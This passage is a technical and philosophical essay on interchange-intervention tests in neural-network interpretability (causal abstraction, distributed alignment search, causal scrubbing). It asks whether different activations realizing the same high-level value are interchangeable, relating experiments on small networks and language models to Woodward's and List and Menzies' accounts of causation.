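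Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce interchange intervention training, in which a network learns to match the high-level model's predictions after swaps. One training step on one swap raises this network's IIA to 100%. H1 still has two realizers of "true", now about 0.55 and 0.50, but the step changed the weights and the threshold enough that both lead to the predicted answer in every base.

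### Constructive abstraction

In the theory behind the swap test, the exact relation between a network and a correct high-level model is called constructive abstraction. Geiger and colleagues define it as follows in *Causal Abstraction*.

1. Assign each high-level variable its own group of variables in the network. Groups can't be empty or overlap, and some of the network's variables may belong to no group.
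2. For each group, choose a map from the group's joint values to the values of the high-level variable. The map may leave some joint values without a label, but it must reach every high-level value.
3. Use these maps to translate complete states of the network into complete states of the high-level model. The maps also translate interventions: fixing a group at h becomes fixing its high-level variable at the value that h maps to.
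4. Check every intervention that has a translation. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model.

In symbols, with L for the network, H for the high-level model and i for an intervention on the network, the requirement is

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Run gives the state that a model settles into, τ translates states and ω translates interventions.

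Constancy follows in a few steps. Let h and h′ be two activations in the class of the value v. Let i be the intervention that gives the network the input b and fixes the site at h, and let i′ be the same intervention with h′ in place of h. Both translate into the same high-level intervention, j, which sets the input to b and V to v. The definition then requires

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_j) = τ(Run(L_i′)).

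The two runs therefore translate into the same high-level state, including the same output. Since b, v, h and h′ were arbitrary, constancy holds for every base and every class.

This derivation doesn't depend on what the high-level model computes. Any high-level model that merges h and h′ into one value implies constancy for them.

The maps may leave some activations unlabeled, but Geiger and colleagues explain in their paper on computational explanation that the definition can't be satisfied by labeling only the convenient activations among those that inputs produce. The input maps reach every high-level input, so the corresponding runs of the network must have translations, which requires the maps to label every activation in those runs. Interchange interventions use only these activations, so every interchange intervention has a translation and falls under the definition.

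With several high-level variables, constructive abstraction requires more than a perfect IIA for each variable separately. An experimenter can also replace two variables at once, each from a different source, which adds 81³ (531,441) combinations in the equality task with three shapes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues avoid this complication when defining IIA by first removing from the high-level model every intermediate variable except the one being tested.

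### Every swap in a small network

The paper on computational explanation illustrates constructive abstraction with the small equality network whose realizers appeared earlier.

Let p be the absolute difference within the first pair of inputs and q the absolute difference within the second. The two units at the first pair's site add up to p, and two similar units add up to q. The next layer computes ReLU(p − q), ReLU(q − p), p and q. The output unit adds the first two, which gives |p − q|, and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

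output = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

An output of at most 0 means "same relation". If p and q are equal, |p − q| is 0 and the rest can't be positive, so the output is 0. If one is 1 and the other is 0, the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means "different relation".

The minus sign is essential because if the network added 0.99(p + q) instead, the output would be 1.98 when both pairs differ, and the answer would be wrong. The weight must also be slightly smaller than 1 in size, because subtracting all of p + q would make the output 0 for every input.

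The table shows what happens when we put each realizer of "different", (1, 0) and (0, 1), into the first pair's site in four bases. "Yes" means the two pairs stand in the same relation.

| Base | Normal answer | Answer with (1, 0) | Answer with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | No | No | No |
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | No | Yes | Yes |

Once we fix the first pair's site, the base affects the answer only through q, so these rows represent all 16 possible bases. Constancy holds because the last two columns agree in every row. In the first two rows, the base already has the value "different", and the (0, 1) column is a same-value swap. In the last two rows, the base has the value "same", so the comparison is between two sources. Difference holds in those rows because both realizers change the normal answer. Mechanism also holds because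 all the answers match the high-level model's predictions.

Because the site's two units have identical outgoing weights, no base could make (1, 0) and (0, 1) have different effects.

"Same" has only one realizer, (0, 0), so constancy holds trivially for that class. As a result, few same-value swaps are informative. The 16 inputs form 256 ordered pairs, of which 128 are same-value pairs. In 64 of these, the swap replaces (0, 0) with (0, 0). In another 32, it replaces (1, 0) or (0, 1) with an identical activation. These 96 swaps would leave the answer unchanged however the rest of the network worked. Only the remaining 32 change the activation at the site.

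An inert site would pass all 128 same-value swaps on this task. It would fail all 128 different-value swaps, because changing one pair's relation always changes the correct answer. Its IIA would therefore be 50%.

These results apply only to the network's yes-or-no answers and to the activations that inputs of 0 and 1 produce. They may not hold for larger activations at the same site or for the size of the raw output.

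### Merging values and ignoring variables

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues connect the formal theory to the philosophy of causation and show that three operations are enough to get from a network to a high-level model. Marginalization removes a variable and links its causes directly to its effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value. In the equality network, we marginalize the second layer, merge the two units at each site into one variable, and merge the values (1, 0) and (0, 1) into "different".

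Geiger and colleagues link value merge to proportionality, citing Yablo and Woodward. They link marginalization to separate work by Lewis and Woodward on causal relations that are insensitive to changes in background variables. A relation is insensitive to a background variable if we can ignore that variable and still correctly describe how the cause produces its effect.

This use of "insensitive" differs from List and Menzies'. A background variable is separate from the cause, whereas a realizer is the form the cause itself takes. In the formal theory, the question about realizers arises when we merge values, the operation Geiger and colleagues connect with proportionality.

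Merging values can produce a false model. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which X is 0 or 1 and Y is X + 2. If we merge both values of X into one, the merged variable can't determine whether Y is 2 or 3, so the result is not a constructive abstraction.

Their more elaborate example has the same problem, although they present it as a success. A network finds the larger of two positive numbers, x1 and x2. Its three hidden units are ReLU(x1 − x2), ReLU(x2 − x1) and x1 + x2, and its output is half the sum of these units. They marginalize the third unit, merge the first two into one variable, and then merge that variable's values so it records only whether x1 is at least as large as x2. The resulting high-level model outputs x1 if x1 is at least as large and x2 otherwise. They call this model a constructive abstraction of the network.

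The high-level model gives the right answer on every ordinary input, but a same-value swap refutes it. On the base input (2, 1), the first two units are (1, 0) and the output is 2. On the source input (5, 1), the first number is again larger, and the two units are (4, 0). If we put (4, 0) into the base run, the third quantity is still 2 + 1 = 3, so the output is (4 + 3)/2 = 3.5, whereas the high-level model predicts 2. Both activations have the same high-level value, but the output also depends on how much larger the first number is.

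A less drastic merge would work, with the absolute difference between the two numbers as the high-level variable. The value 4 then has two realizers, (4, 0) and (0, 4), which are interchangeable because the output depends only on the sum of the two units. This variable is coarser than the pair of activations but keeps everything about them that affects the output.

### Ambiguous manipulations

An instruction to set the first sum to 9 doesn't specify which realizer of 9 to use. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004), Spirtes and Scheines discuss this problem for causal inference in general. They call a manipulation of a variable ambiguous if specifying the variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying causes.

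Their example is total cholesterol, which depends on the levels of HDL and LDL. Unlike in Rellihan's version, HDL here helps to prevent heart disease. They consider two hypothetical sets of probabilities:

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Risk of heart disease, first case | Risk, second case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 40% | 10% |
| High | Low | Medium | 10% | 30% |
| Low | High | Medium | 80% | 30% |
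| High | High | High | 30% | 80% |

In the first case, setting total cholesterol to medium could lead to a risk of 10% or 80%, depending on how we do it. The risk in the untreated population is about 48%, so the same instruction could lower or raise it.

A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem. If everyone in the treatment group took a drug that raised HDL and lowered LDL, the measured risk would be 10%, and the results wouldn't show that reaching the same total another way would give a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines consider such an answer misleading and suggest reporting the whole range of possible effects, assigning probabilities to the underlying states, or answering "can't tell".

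In the second case, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 30% risk of heart disease, so Spirtes and Scheines call the effect determinate. In the same example, HDL alone causes another disease, whose probability is 90% if HDL is high and 20% if it is low. The effect of a medium total on that disease still depends on how we reach it. Determinacy is therefore relative to a particular effect, as irrelevance is for Woodward.

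The corresponding condition for a network is constancy, which means that every activation in the class gives the same output. An interchange intervention is unambiguous because the source supplies a complete activation. The high-level description of the intervention is ambiguous because it specifies only the class, but this is harmless if constancy holds.

Woodward mentions ambiguous manipulations when he compares (M*) with the stricter (M**), which requires all interventions that make some particular change in X to change Y in the same way. One argument for (M**) is that if the result depends on how we set X to a value, then a statement about what would happen if X had that value is false. When constancy holds, we don't have to choose between (M*) and (M**) for the tested activations, because if one change from v to v′ changes the output in a given base, every other change from v to v′ in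 that base has the same result.

Spirtes and Scheines point out that a determinate effect conflicts with faithfulness, a common assumption in causal inference that variables are statistically independent only where the structure of the causal graph implies it. In the second cholesterol case, heart disease is independent of HDL and LDL given the total only because both medium risks happen to be exactly 30%. Spirtes and Scheines therefore modify the assumption to allow for such cases.

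A network's final answer can stay the same without such an exact match. In the retrained network for "and", the two realizers of "true" still have different activations, but both are large enough to put the sum on the correct side of the threshold. Small changes to the weights wouldn't alter any answer.

A swap experiment can have the same problem as the randomized trial. Always using (4, 5, 6) as the source when setting the sum to 9 is like testing only one drug. To test whether the realizer matters, the researcher has to keep the base and the high-level value fixed and use several sources that produce different activations.

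## What have such swaps found in trained networks?

Researchers usually swap activations in trained networks to find where a network represents something, not to test whether it matters which realizer is present. They tend to combine same-value and different-value swaps into one score, or to score only swaps that should change the answer. Among the main studies, only one, from 2026, reports separate scores for the two kinds of swap, and only for a small network.

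### Sets of interchangeable inputs

In the 2021 paper with the adding network, Geiger and colleagues also ran a large experiment on natural-language inference. In this task, a network decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences came from templates full of quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

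The high-level model compares matching phrases in the two sentences and combines the results step by step. It has 14 intermediate variables, such as the relation between the two object noun phrases. The researchers tested these one at a time in BERT, a pretrained language model that they trained further on this task, and in a recurrent network, an older design. BERT answered 88.5% of test examples correctly, and the recurrent network answered 46.3%.

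For each variable and each candidate site, they took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly and ran all one million ordered pairs. They didn't expect every swap to succeed, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which every swap does:

1. Connect two examples if the swap gives the predicted answer in both directions, with either one as the base.
2. Find the largest group in which every example is connected to every other.
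3. Accept the group only if at least one swap within it should change the answer.

Every swap within such a group gives the predicted answer, so constancy holds there. Step 3 excludes inert sites, but it requires only one swap that changes the answer, so same-value swaps could still make up much of a group.

For almost all the variables, BERT had groups that covered a substantial share of the 1,000 examples, while the recurrent network's groups were much smaller. The best site for the object noun phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, above the adjective in the premise. A probe could recover the same relation at nearly every site tested, but swaps worked at only a few.

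Woodward allows for irrelevance that holds only within some range of lower-level states, and these groups are such ranges. But the researchers assembled each group from examples that had already passed, so we can't tell from the result what the excluded examples have in common, or whether a new example would belong.

The study also gives a success rate for each site, but this rate includes only swaps that should change the answer, all of which are different-value swaps. Same-value swaps affected the size of the groups but were not scored separately.

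### Learning which directions to swap

The sites in the 2021 study were whole activation vectors at particular word positions. A network may instead spread a variable over many units that also carry other information, as in the small network for "and" whose weights rotate its inputs by 20 degrees. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find sites of this kind. It works as follows:

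1. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, k, for the high-level variable.
2. Start with some rotation of the layer's activation space. A rotation describes the same vector along new axes, so it loses no information.
3. Run the network on the base and on the source, and rotate both activation vectors.
4. Replace the first k coordinates of the base's rotated vector with those of the source, and leave the others alone.
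5. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its computation.
6. Measure how far the output is from the high-level model's prediction, and adjust the rotation slightly to reduce the error.
7. Repeat with many pairs. The network's own weights never change.

The site is then the set of k directions the rotation picked out, and a realizer is a setting of those k coordinates. The error in step 6 includes every same-value swap that wrongly changes the output, so the search favors directions in which differences within a class don't matter. It can leave, in the coordinates that keep their base values, details that would wrongly change the output if they were swapped. A high score therefore partly reflects how the directions were chosen.

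The researchers first applied DAS to the equality task. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it answered perfectly. They represented the objects by random vectors, including vectors the network had never seen in training. They learned each rotation from 640,000 examples of swaps. The table gives the IIA at the first hidden layer.

| High-level variable | Layer of 16 units, 8 dimensions per variable | Layer of 32 units, 16 dimensions per variable | Best result from searching groups of units |
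|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in both pairs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Relation in the first pair only | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Guessing would give about 0.50. The DAS scores are the best of three runs, on the same swaps that the researchers used to learn the rotation. DAS couldn't raise the IIA of small untrained networks with random weights, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer offers many directions to choose from.

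A second experiment used BERT on a simpler inference task. The premise and hypothesis differ in one word (for example, "taxi" becomes "car"), and about half the examples contain a negation that reverses the answer. The high-level model has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. At BERT's ninth layer, with 256 dimensions for each variable, IIA reached 1.00.

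The researchers then tested whether those directions also contained the identity of a single word, by keeping the first rotation fixed and learning another one inside it. They found the word's identity in BERT, with an IIA of 0.97 to 0.98. When they used the same procedure on the equality network, they found no trace of the first object's identity, with scores around 0.51.

The two networks thus seem to have very different kinds of classes. The equality network apparently keeps only whether the objects match and discards which objects they were. In BERT, the realizers of "entails" still carry the words themselves, so "taxi" with "car" has a different realizer from other entailing pairs, and an experimenter can manipulate that difference separately. Yet replacing the whole realizer with another from the same class leaves the answer as predicted. This resembles the pigeon that pecks at any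 red target, where the exact shade is present but makes no further difference. The researchers describe what BERT holds at this site as a data structure containing two words, not a representation of entailment.

In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues automated more of the search and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The task was to say whether a price fell between two limits. They found sites for two yes-or-no variables, one for each limit.

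None of these experiments separates same-value from different-value swaps. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) note in *PLOT* that the original DAS study, the Alpaca study and the 2025 benchmark *MIB* all mixed the two. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because a method that finds nothing can still score well if most of the test swaps leave the variable unchanged.

### Training a network to pass

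Interchange intervention training, the method that repaired the small network for "and", uses the same kind of error as DAS, but it adjusts the network's weights instead of a rotation. The researcher chooses the site in advance.

Researchers analyzing a finished network have to guess which sites to test, and if they guess wrong, they can miss structure that is there. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* gives this as the reason to train the network to use a chosen site, which removes the guesswork. A high score after such training shows only that the training worked, not that ordinary training produces interchangeable realizers.

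### Resampling within a class

Causal scrubbing, published in 2022 by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, comes closest to a pure same-value test. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* presents it as a way to evaluate hypotheses about what information each part of a network contains and how the network combines it. If a part matters only because it computes some feature of the input, its activation on one input should work as well as its activation on any other input with the same value of that feature.

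One of their test cases was a small transformer that reads up to 40 brackets and classifies them as balanced, like "(())", or unbalanced, like "())(". It has three layers, each with two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions. The researchers thought the model made two checks. Two heads would check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Another head would work from right to left and check that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones. A string is balanced if it passes both checks.

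The procedure tests this hypothesis as follows:

1. Pick a reference string and note its correct label.
2. For each head that the hypothesis mentions, pick another string that agrees with the reference on the feature that the head supposedly computes. For a counting head, the two strings must both pass or both fail the counting check.
3. If the hypothesis also says where a head gets its information, pick strings for those earlier parts in the same way, matching them to the string chosen for the head.
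4. For everything that the hypothesis calls unimportant, pick a string at random.
5. Run the network with each part processing its own string, and compare the answer with the reference string's label.

A single component may feed several others, so the procedure first rewrites the network as a tree with a separate copy for each path. The score is the share of "loss recovered", where loss measures error and gives heavy weight to confident mistakes. A score of 100% means the loss equals that of the untouched network, and 0% means it equals the loss when that network's answers are paired with randomly shuffled labels. The researchers used 2,000 runs for each hypothesis.

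| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Two heads compare the numbers of brackets, and another does the right-to-left check | 88% |
| The same, but the two heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 93% |
| In addition, those two heads get their count from one particular head in the first layer | 88% |
| The same, but with that first-layer head running on a random string | 84% |
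| The most detailed account of the whole network | 72% |

Another experiment directly tested whether the details within a class matter. The researchers had a formula that predicted the first-layer head's activation from the proportion of opening brackets. They split the activation into the predicted part and a remainder, then took the remainder from any string, while still requiring the strings for the predicted part to agree on the counting check. The loss hardly changed, so the remainder made little difference to the answer.

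These percentages are less impressive than they sound. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26% probability of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57. The network with shuffled labels had a loss of 4.30 because its answers were very confident. On this scale, the constant guess recovers about 87% of the loss, nearly as much as two of the hypotheses in the table and more than the most detailed one. The researchers acknowledged that their final result was worse than a constant model, but still considered it meaningful because they expected the scrubbed network to do much better if they rescaled its overconfident outputs. In the experiment with the remainder, the network was right 87% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

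The test case for language models was induction, the tendency to continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now reaches "A" again, the model predicts "B". On the standard account, one attention head records which word preceded "B", and a later head uses that record to find "B" and copy it. Replacing the earlier head's activation with its activation on any other text that has "A" in the same place should therefore not change the prediction. A coauthor of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* later commented that the explanations of induction and bracket balancing scored "like 20% and 50%", lower than the published figures for brackets. The coauthor concluded that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had described, but was confused about what the percentages mean. Redwood stopped working on interpretability a few months later, partly because of these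 results.

Causal scrubbing can give a poor score even when the realizers of every named feature are perfectly interchangeable. It replaces many activations at once, including all those that are unimportant according to the hypothesis. If one of these does matter, replacing it raises the loss.

The procedure can also fail to reject a false hypothesis. The researchers found that it barely penalizes a hypothesis that names a feature closely correlated with the real one. Their first account of the counting heads left out the check on the first bracket and still recovered 88%. They wrote that nobody could have told from that result alone that the account needed improving. The procedure also can't test a feature that only one input in the dataset has, because there is no other input to swap in. Similarly, "same" had only one realizer in the hand-built equality network.

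Like any same-value test, causal scrubbing doesn't show whether a component is inert, so the researchers also ran the first-layer head on random strings. The drop from 88% to 84% was evidence that the head's output mattered, though not much. A reader suggested adding swaps that ought to change the network's behavior. A member of the team called the idea promising but worried that such swaps could put the network into states it never normally enters, so that a correct hypothesis might fail.

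### Scoring the swaps separately

Chang and colleagues reported the two kinds of swap separately for the equality task. They mainly aimed to find sites faster than DAS does. Their method, PLOT, records how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's output and how swaps at each candidate site change the network's output. It then matches variables with sites whose swaps have similar effects.

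The experiment used small networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, trained on pairs drawn from 100 objects. For each of the two equality variables, it tested 1,000 different-value swaps and 1,000 same-value swaps that had not been used to find the site. The experiment was repeated ten times, and the table shows the average share of swaps that produced the predicted answer.

| Variable | Swap | PLOT | DAS |
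|---|---|---|---|
| First pair's relation | Different-value | 99.23% | 99.38% |
| First pair's relation | Same-value | 99.88% | 99.98% |
| Second pair's relation | Different-value | 99.13% | 99.34% |
| Second pair's relation | Same-value | 99.01% | 99.99% |

For DAS, this amounts to 3 failures in 20,000 same-value swaps and 128 in 20,000 different-value swaps. The same-value result is the most direct published evidence of constancy in a trained network. Replacing the realizer with another from the base's own class almost never changed the answer, even though 9,900 ordered pairs of unequal objects could produce realizers of "different".

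The other 128 failures could be violations of constancy or faults in the high-level model. Telling which would require testing each base with several sources and scoring the results as a group.

PLOT's intervention adds a multiple of the difference between source and base activations, so it is also not always a plain swap. The researchers tune the multiple to get the best score. The result can be an activation that no input produces, in which case it is not a realizer in the sense used for DAS.

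Chang and colleagues also studied a recurrent network that adds two 4-bit binary numbers. The high-level variables are the carries from one column to the next. They tested each of 64 bases with 26 sources, of which 8 changed a single input digit and 18 changed a carry. DAS scored 99.1%, and the best version of PLOT that didn't use DAS scored 93.6%. They again tested same-value and different-value swaps separately, but published only the equally weighted average of the two.

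### Positions and letters

*MIB*, the 2025 benchmark, includes a multiple-choice task for language models. A prompt states that a banana is yellow, asks what color a banana is, and lists four colors, each labeled with a letter. The high-level model first finds the position of the right color and then looks up its letter. Position and letter are separate variables, and the benchmark's source prompts can distinguish them. Suppose the base prompt lists A red, B blue, C yellow and D green, so the answer is C.

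| Source | Source's own answer | Prediction after swapping the position | Prediction after swapping the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green, B yellow, C red, D blue | B | B | B |
| H red, T blue, P yellow, X green | P | C | P |
| H green, T yellow, P red, X blue | T | B | T |

The middle row is a same-value swap for the position variable. Yellow is third in both lists, so the answer should remain C even though the source has different letters.

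Chang and colleagues ran this task on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with 26 layers. *MIB*'s public dataset has only 210 rows, so they generated 10,000 of their own and kept pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly. They also scored answers more strictly, requiring the model's most probable next token to be the expected letter, whereas *MIB* accepts any continuation that contains that letter after a space.

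Over five runs, DAS averaged 92.2% for the position and 87.0% for the letter. With its default settings and without DAS, PLOT got at best 76.4% for the position and 95.8% for the letter. But all 200 test pairs for each variable were different-value swaps, so the test for position would never include the middle row of the table. Although Chang and colleagues criticize earlier work for mixing the two kinds of swap, their results on a language model include no same-value test.

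The scores are still indirect evidence of constancy. If nearly every source whose answer is in second place leads the model to choose the base's second letter, most of those activations must be interchangeable for this purpose. The cause of the 7.8% of failures for position remains unknown. It could be the realizers, the choice of site or a mistake in the high-level model.

### Two ways to reach March

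*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the same two realizers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B can be interchangeable in one setting and not in another. The researchers asked the model questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain additions. With offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered about 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions.

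Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle, so one might expect the model to move six steps around it. To test this, the researchers used DAS at the last position in the prompt, with subspaces of up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition. Just before the final part of layer 18, they could swap the starting month with close to 100% accuracy. Just after it, that accuracy fell by about 80 points, and swaps of the resulting month began to work, also reaching 100%. The model evidently combines the two inputs in layer 18.

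The model computes an ordinary sum there. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The researchers confirmed this by moving activations between tasks. When they put the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Across such swaps, the model gave the predicted month about as often as it correctly answers ordinary questions about months.

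The high-level value "March" therefore has more than one realizer at this site. "One month after February" gives 3 and "nine months after June" gives 15, and in a question about months, both lead to March. But when Feucht and colleagues put such activations into addition prompts, the model answered 3 for the first and 15 for the second. Over 60% of swaps from months to addition gave the predicted sum, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. The swaps never made the model name a month.

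Whether 3 and 15 satisfy constancy thus depends on which bases we allow. They appear interchangeable if the bases are all questions about months, but not if the bases also include additions. Woodward would say that the difference between 3 and 15 is irrelevant to one effect and relevant to another. List and Menzies would have to decide whether a change of task is an admissible change in background conditions.

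The difference survives because of how the model represents numbers. On a circle of 12 months, 3 and 15 would be the same point. Llama instead uses several circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic and keep the two sums distinct. Within the final part of layer 18, addition depends mostly on 28 units, about 0.2% of the total. Setting them to zero cut the model's accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in that part of the layer left it at 86%.

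Even within questions about months, large sums seem to be less reliable realizers. For example, the model gives the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October, where the sum is 30 and the correct answer is June. When the researchers moved activations from wrongly answered questions like this one into addition prompts, the model produced the correct sum in 63% of cases, so it had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month. A sum of 6 also stands for June, and if the model converts 6 more reliably than 30, the choice of realizer affects the month it names. The study's main results don't show how often this happens, because they give a single IIA for each variable, task and layer and don't separate same-value from different-value swaps.

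## Does the test reach the lower-level variations that the philosophers mean?

An interchange intervention takes its replacement activation from a run on an actual input, so it can try only the realizers that the chosen inputs produce. List and Menzies's condition covers the closest worlds without the actual realizer, and Woodward's covers every realizer consistent with the high-level values. Each of these three ranges can include realizers that the others leave out, so the same network can count as realization-insensitive under one and not under another.

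### A gap of 200

The hand-built equality network passes every swap when its inputs are 0 and 1, but it can take any numbers as inputs. Let p again be the gap (the absolute difference) within the first pair and q the gap within the second. If p is larger than q and q is above 0, the final unit receives

(p − q) − 0.99(p + q) = 0.01p − 1.99q.

This is positive exactly when p is more than 199 times q. Both pairs then contain unequal numbers, so the correct answer is "same relation", but the network's answer is "different relations". With gaps of 199 and 1 the output is 0, which is correct. With gaps of 200 and 1 it is 0.01, which is wrong. Only the ratio matters, so gaps of 1 and 0.004 also give a wrong answer.

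A same-value swap can reveal this. In the base (1, 0, 1, 0), the two numbers in each pair differ, and the network answers correctly. The first pair's numbers also differ in the source (200, 0, 1, 0), but the swap changes the site from (1, 0) to (200, 0) and the answer becomes wrong. The two activations therefore aren't interchangeable, even though both realize "different".

Using more inputs may not reveal the problem. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 200. The network then fails only if one gap is 200 and the other is 1, which is true of 1,600 inputs out of about 1.6 billion, or roughly one in a million. The same share of swaps gives a wrong answer, so a random sample of 1,000 swaps has about one chance in a thousand of including a failure.

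An experimenter can also set the site to an activation that no input produces, such as (1, 1). In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues map the site to "same" whenever its two units are equal, which would cover (1, 1) as well as (0, 0). But the next layer adds the two units, so it treats (1, 1) as a gap of 2. If the second pair is equal, the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network gives the wrong answer, "different relations". The map therefore works only if we restrict it to activations that suitable inputs produce.

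| What the experimenter may use | Realizers of "different" at the site | Interchangeable? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of 0 and 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Yes |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 199 | Gaps of 1 to 199, in either unit | Yes |
| Whole numbers from 0 to 200 | The same, plus a gap of 200 | No |
| All real inputs | Every positive gap, in either unit | No |
| Any setting of the two units | Also unequal pairs such as (3, 1) | No |

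### Opposite verdicts

Woodward's complete condition holds for inputs of 0 and 1 but fails for real inputs, because an intervention that sets the first pair to 200 and 0 still leaves that pair "different". His weaker condition, irrelevance within a large range, still applies. The range here is exactly the cases where one gap is 0 or neither gap is more than 199 times the other.

It is less clear what Woodward's condition implies about (1, 1). In the philosophers' examples, the state of the neurons always determines what the monkey intends. But an alignment map may assign no high-level value to an activation, and then we can't say whether switching to that activation keeps the high-level value fixed.

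For inputs of 0 and 1, List and Menzies' definition surprisingly makes the relation realization-sensitive by default. Take the base (1, 0, 1, 0) again, where the actual realizer is (1, 0). Changing either of the first two inputs makes them equal and puts (0, 0) at the site, while getting (0, 1) requires changing both. If fewer changes make a world closer, then the first two inputs are equal in all the closest worlds without (1, 0), so none of those worlds contains another realizer of "different". The relation would be insensitive only if we judged (0, 1) to be as close as (0, 0).

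With real-valued inputs, the closest alternatives to (1, 0) have gaps near 1, such as 0.99 and 1.01. They leave the answer unchanged, so the relation is realization-insensitive. A gap of 200 is too remote to affect this.

| Inputs | Woodward's complete condition | List and Menzies, for the base (1, 0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Holds | Sensitive, if fewer changed inputs make a world closer |
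| All real numbers | Fails | Insensitive, if similar gaps make a world closer |

*List and Menzies on High-Level Causation* (Jäger, 2021) describes a case with the same problem, involving the pigeon that pecks only at red things. Scientists put a crimson disk and a blue disk in a box and draw one at random. They get the crimson one, and the pigeon pecks. If the disk hadn't been crimson, it would have been blue, and the pigeon wouldn't have pecked. List and Menzies' account therefore counts the disk's being crimson as a cause of the pecking, although the pigeon would have pecked at any red disk.

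Jäger's solution adapts an idea of Yablo's. To find out whether the peck required crimson, we suppose that the disk was red but not crimson and ask whether the pigeon would still have pecked. It doesn't matter that the box contained no other red disk.

A same-value swap forces this supposition to be true. The experimenter replaces (1, 0) at the site with (0, 1), however unlikely (0, 1) was to occur there, and sees that the answer doesn't change. In this respect, the swap tests Jäger's condition more directly than it tests List and Menzies'.

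### Near and distant realizers

A random source can supply any member of the class, near or far. The equality network tolerates small changes to a gap but not some large ones, and other networks can do the reverse.

Suppose a site holds a whole number from 1 to 100, each number comes from one input, and all of them are supposed to mean "yes". Three units in the next layer together compute

ReLU(x − 1.5) − 2 ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 2.5).

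This quantity is 0.5 when x is 2 and 0 at every other whole number from 1 to 100. The network answers "no" if the quantity is positive. When the base has 1 at the site, a random same-value swap changes the answer only about once in a hundred tries. But swapping in 2, the closest alternative to 1, does change it. If closeness between numbers is the right kind of similarity, the relation is realization-sensitive at this base, even though nearly every swap leaves the answer unchanged.

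In a nearest-neighbor swap, the researcher would take the sources that have the same high-level value as the base and pick the one whose activation is closest to the base's own. This comes closer to List and Menzies' condition than random swaps do, but only if distance between activations is a good measure of similarity.

Distance can be a poor guide to whether a change affects the output. A layer's weights may map some directions to zero, so even a large change along them has no effect downstream. In the equality network, moving from (1, 0) to (0, 1) covers a distance of 1.41 but leaves the sum of the units unchanged. Moving from (1, 0) to (0.004, 0) covers a shorter distance but changes the answer if the other gap is 1.

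List and Menzies let us disregard some differences when we judge similarity, but we can't count only the differences that change the output. If we did, every alternative that preserved the output would be closer than any that changed it, and we would classify the relation as insensitive whenever at least one alternative preserved the output.

Researchers can also add a little random noise to the activation. This can reach states between the ones that inputs produce, but the researcher must choose how much noise to add. The philosophical definition requires a similar choice. List and Menzies assume that for any possible supposition, some smallest sphere contains a world where it is true. If activations are real numbers and similarity is distance, there is no such sphere for the supposition that the site isn't at (1, 0), because (1.001, 0) is closer than (1.01, 0), and (1.0001, 0) is closer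 still. We therefore have to pick a radius within which all worlds count as equally similar.

Jäger objects that the verdicts depend on the size of the innermost sphere, and that nothing explains what that size should be. Suppose you wave for a taxi. If the sphere is very small, both your intention to wave for a taxi and your more general intention to wave count as causes. A larger sphere includes a world where you wave at a friend, which rules out the general intention. A still larger one includes a world where you intend to wave for a taxi but a friend distracts you, and then neither intention is a cause.

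Ordinary speech doesn't settle the size either, according to Jäger. If Anna bets Beth that the light would come on if she flicked the switch, and she flicks it and the light comes on, Anna wins. Beth can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the cable was brittle and the light might easily have stayed off.

The equality network is just as sensitive to the radius. We start from (1, 0) with a second gap of 1, and the innermost sphere contains every activation within a distance r that real inputs can produce. If r is 0.99, every gap in the sphere is at least 0.01 and the answer is always "same relation", so the first pair's being "different" counts as a cause of that answer. If r is 0.997, the sphere includes a gap of 0.004, where the network gives the other answer. The presence counterfactual is then false, so "different" isn't a cause.

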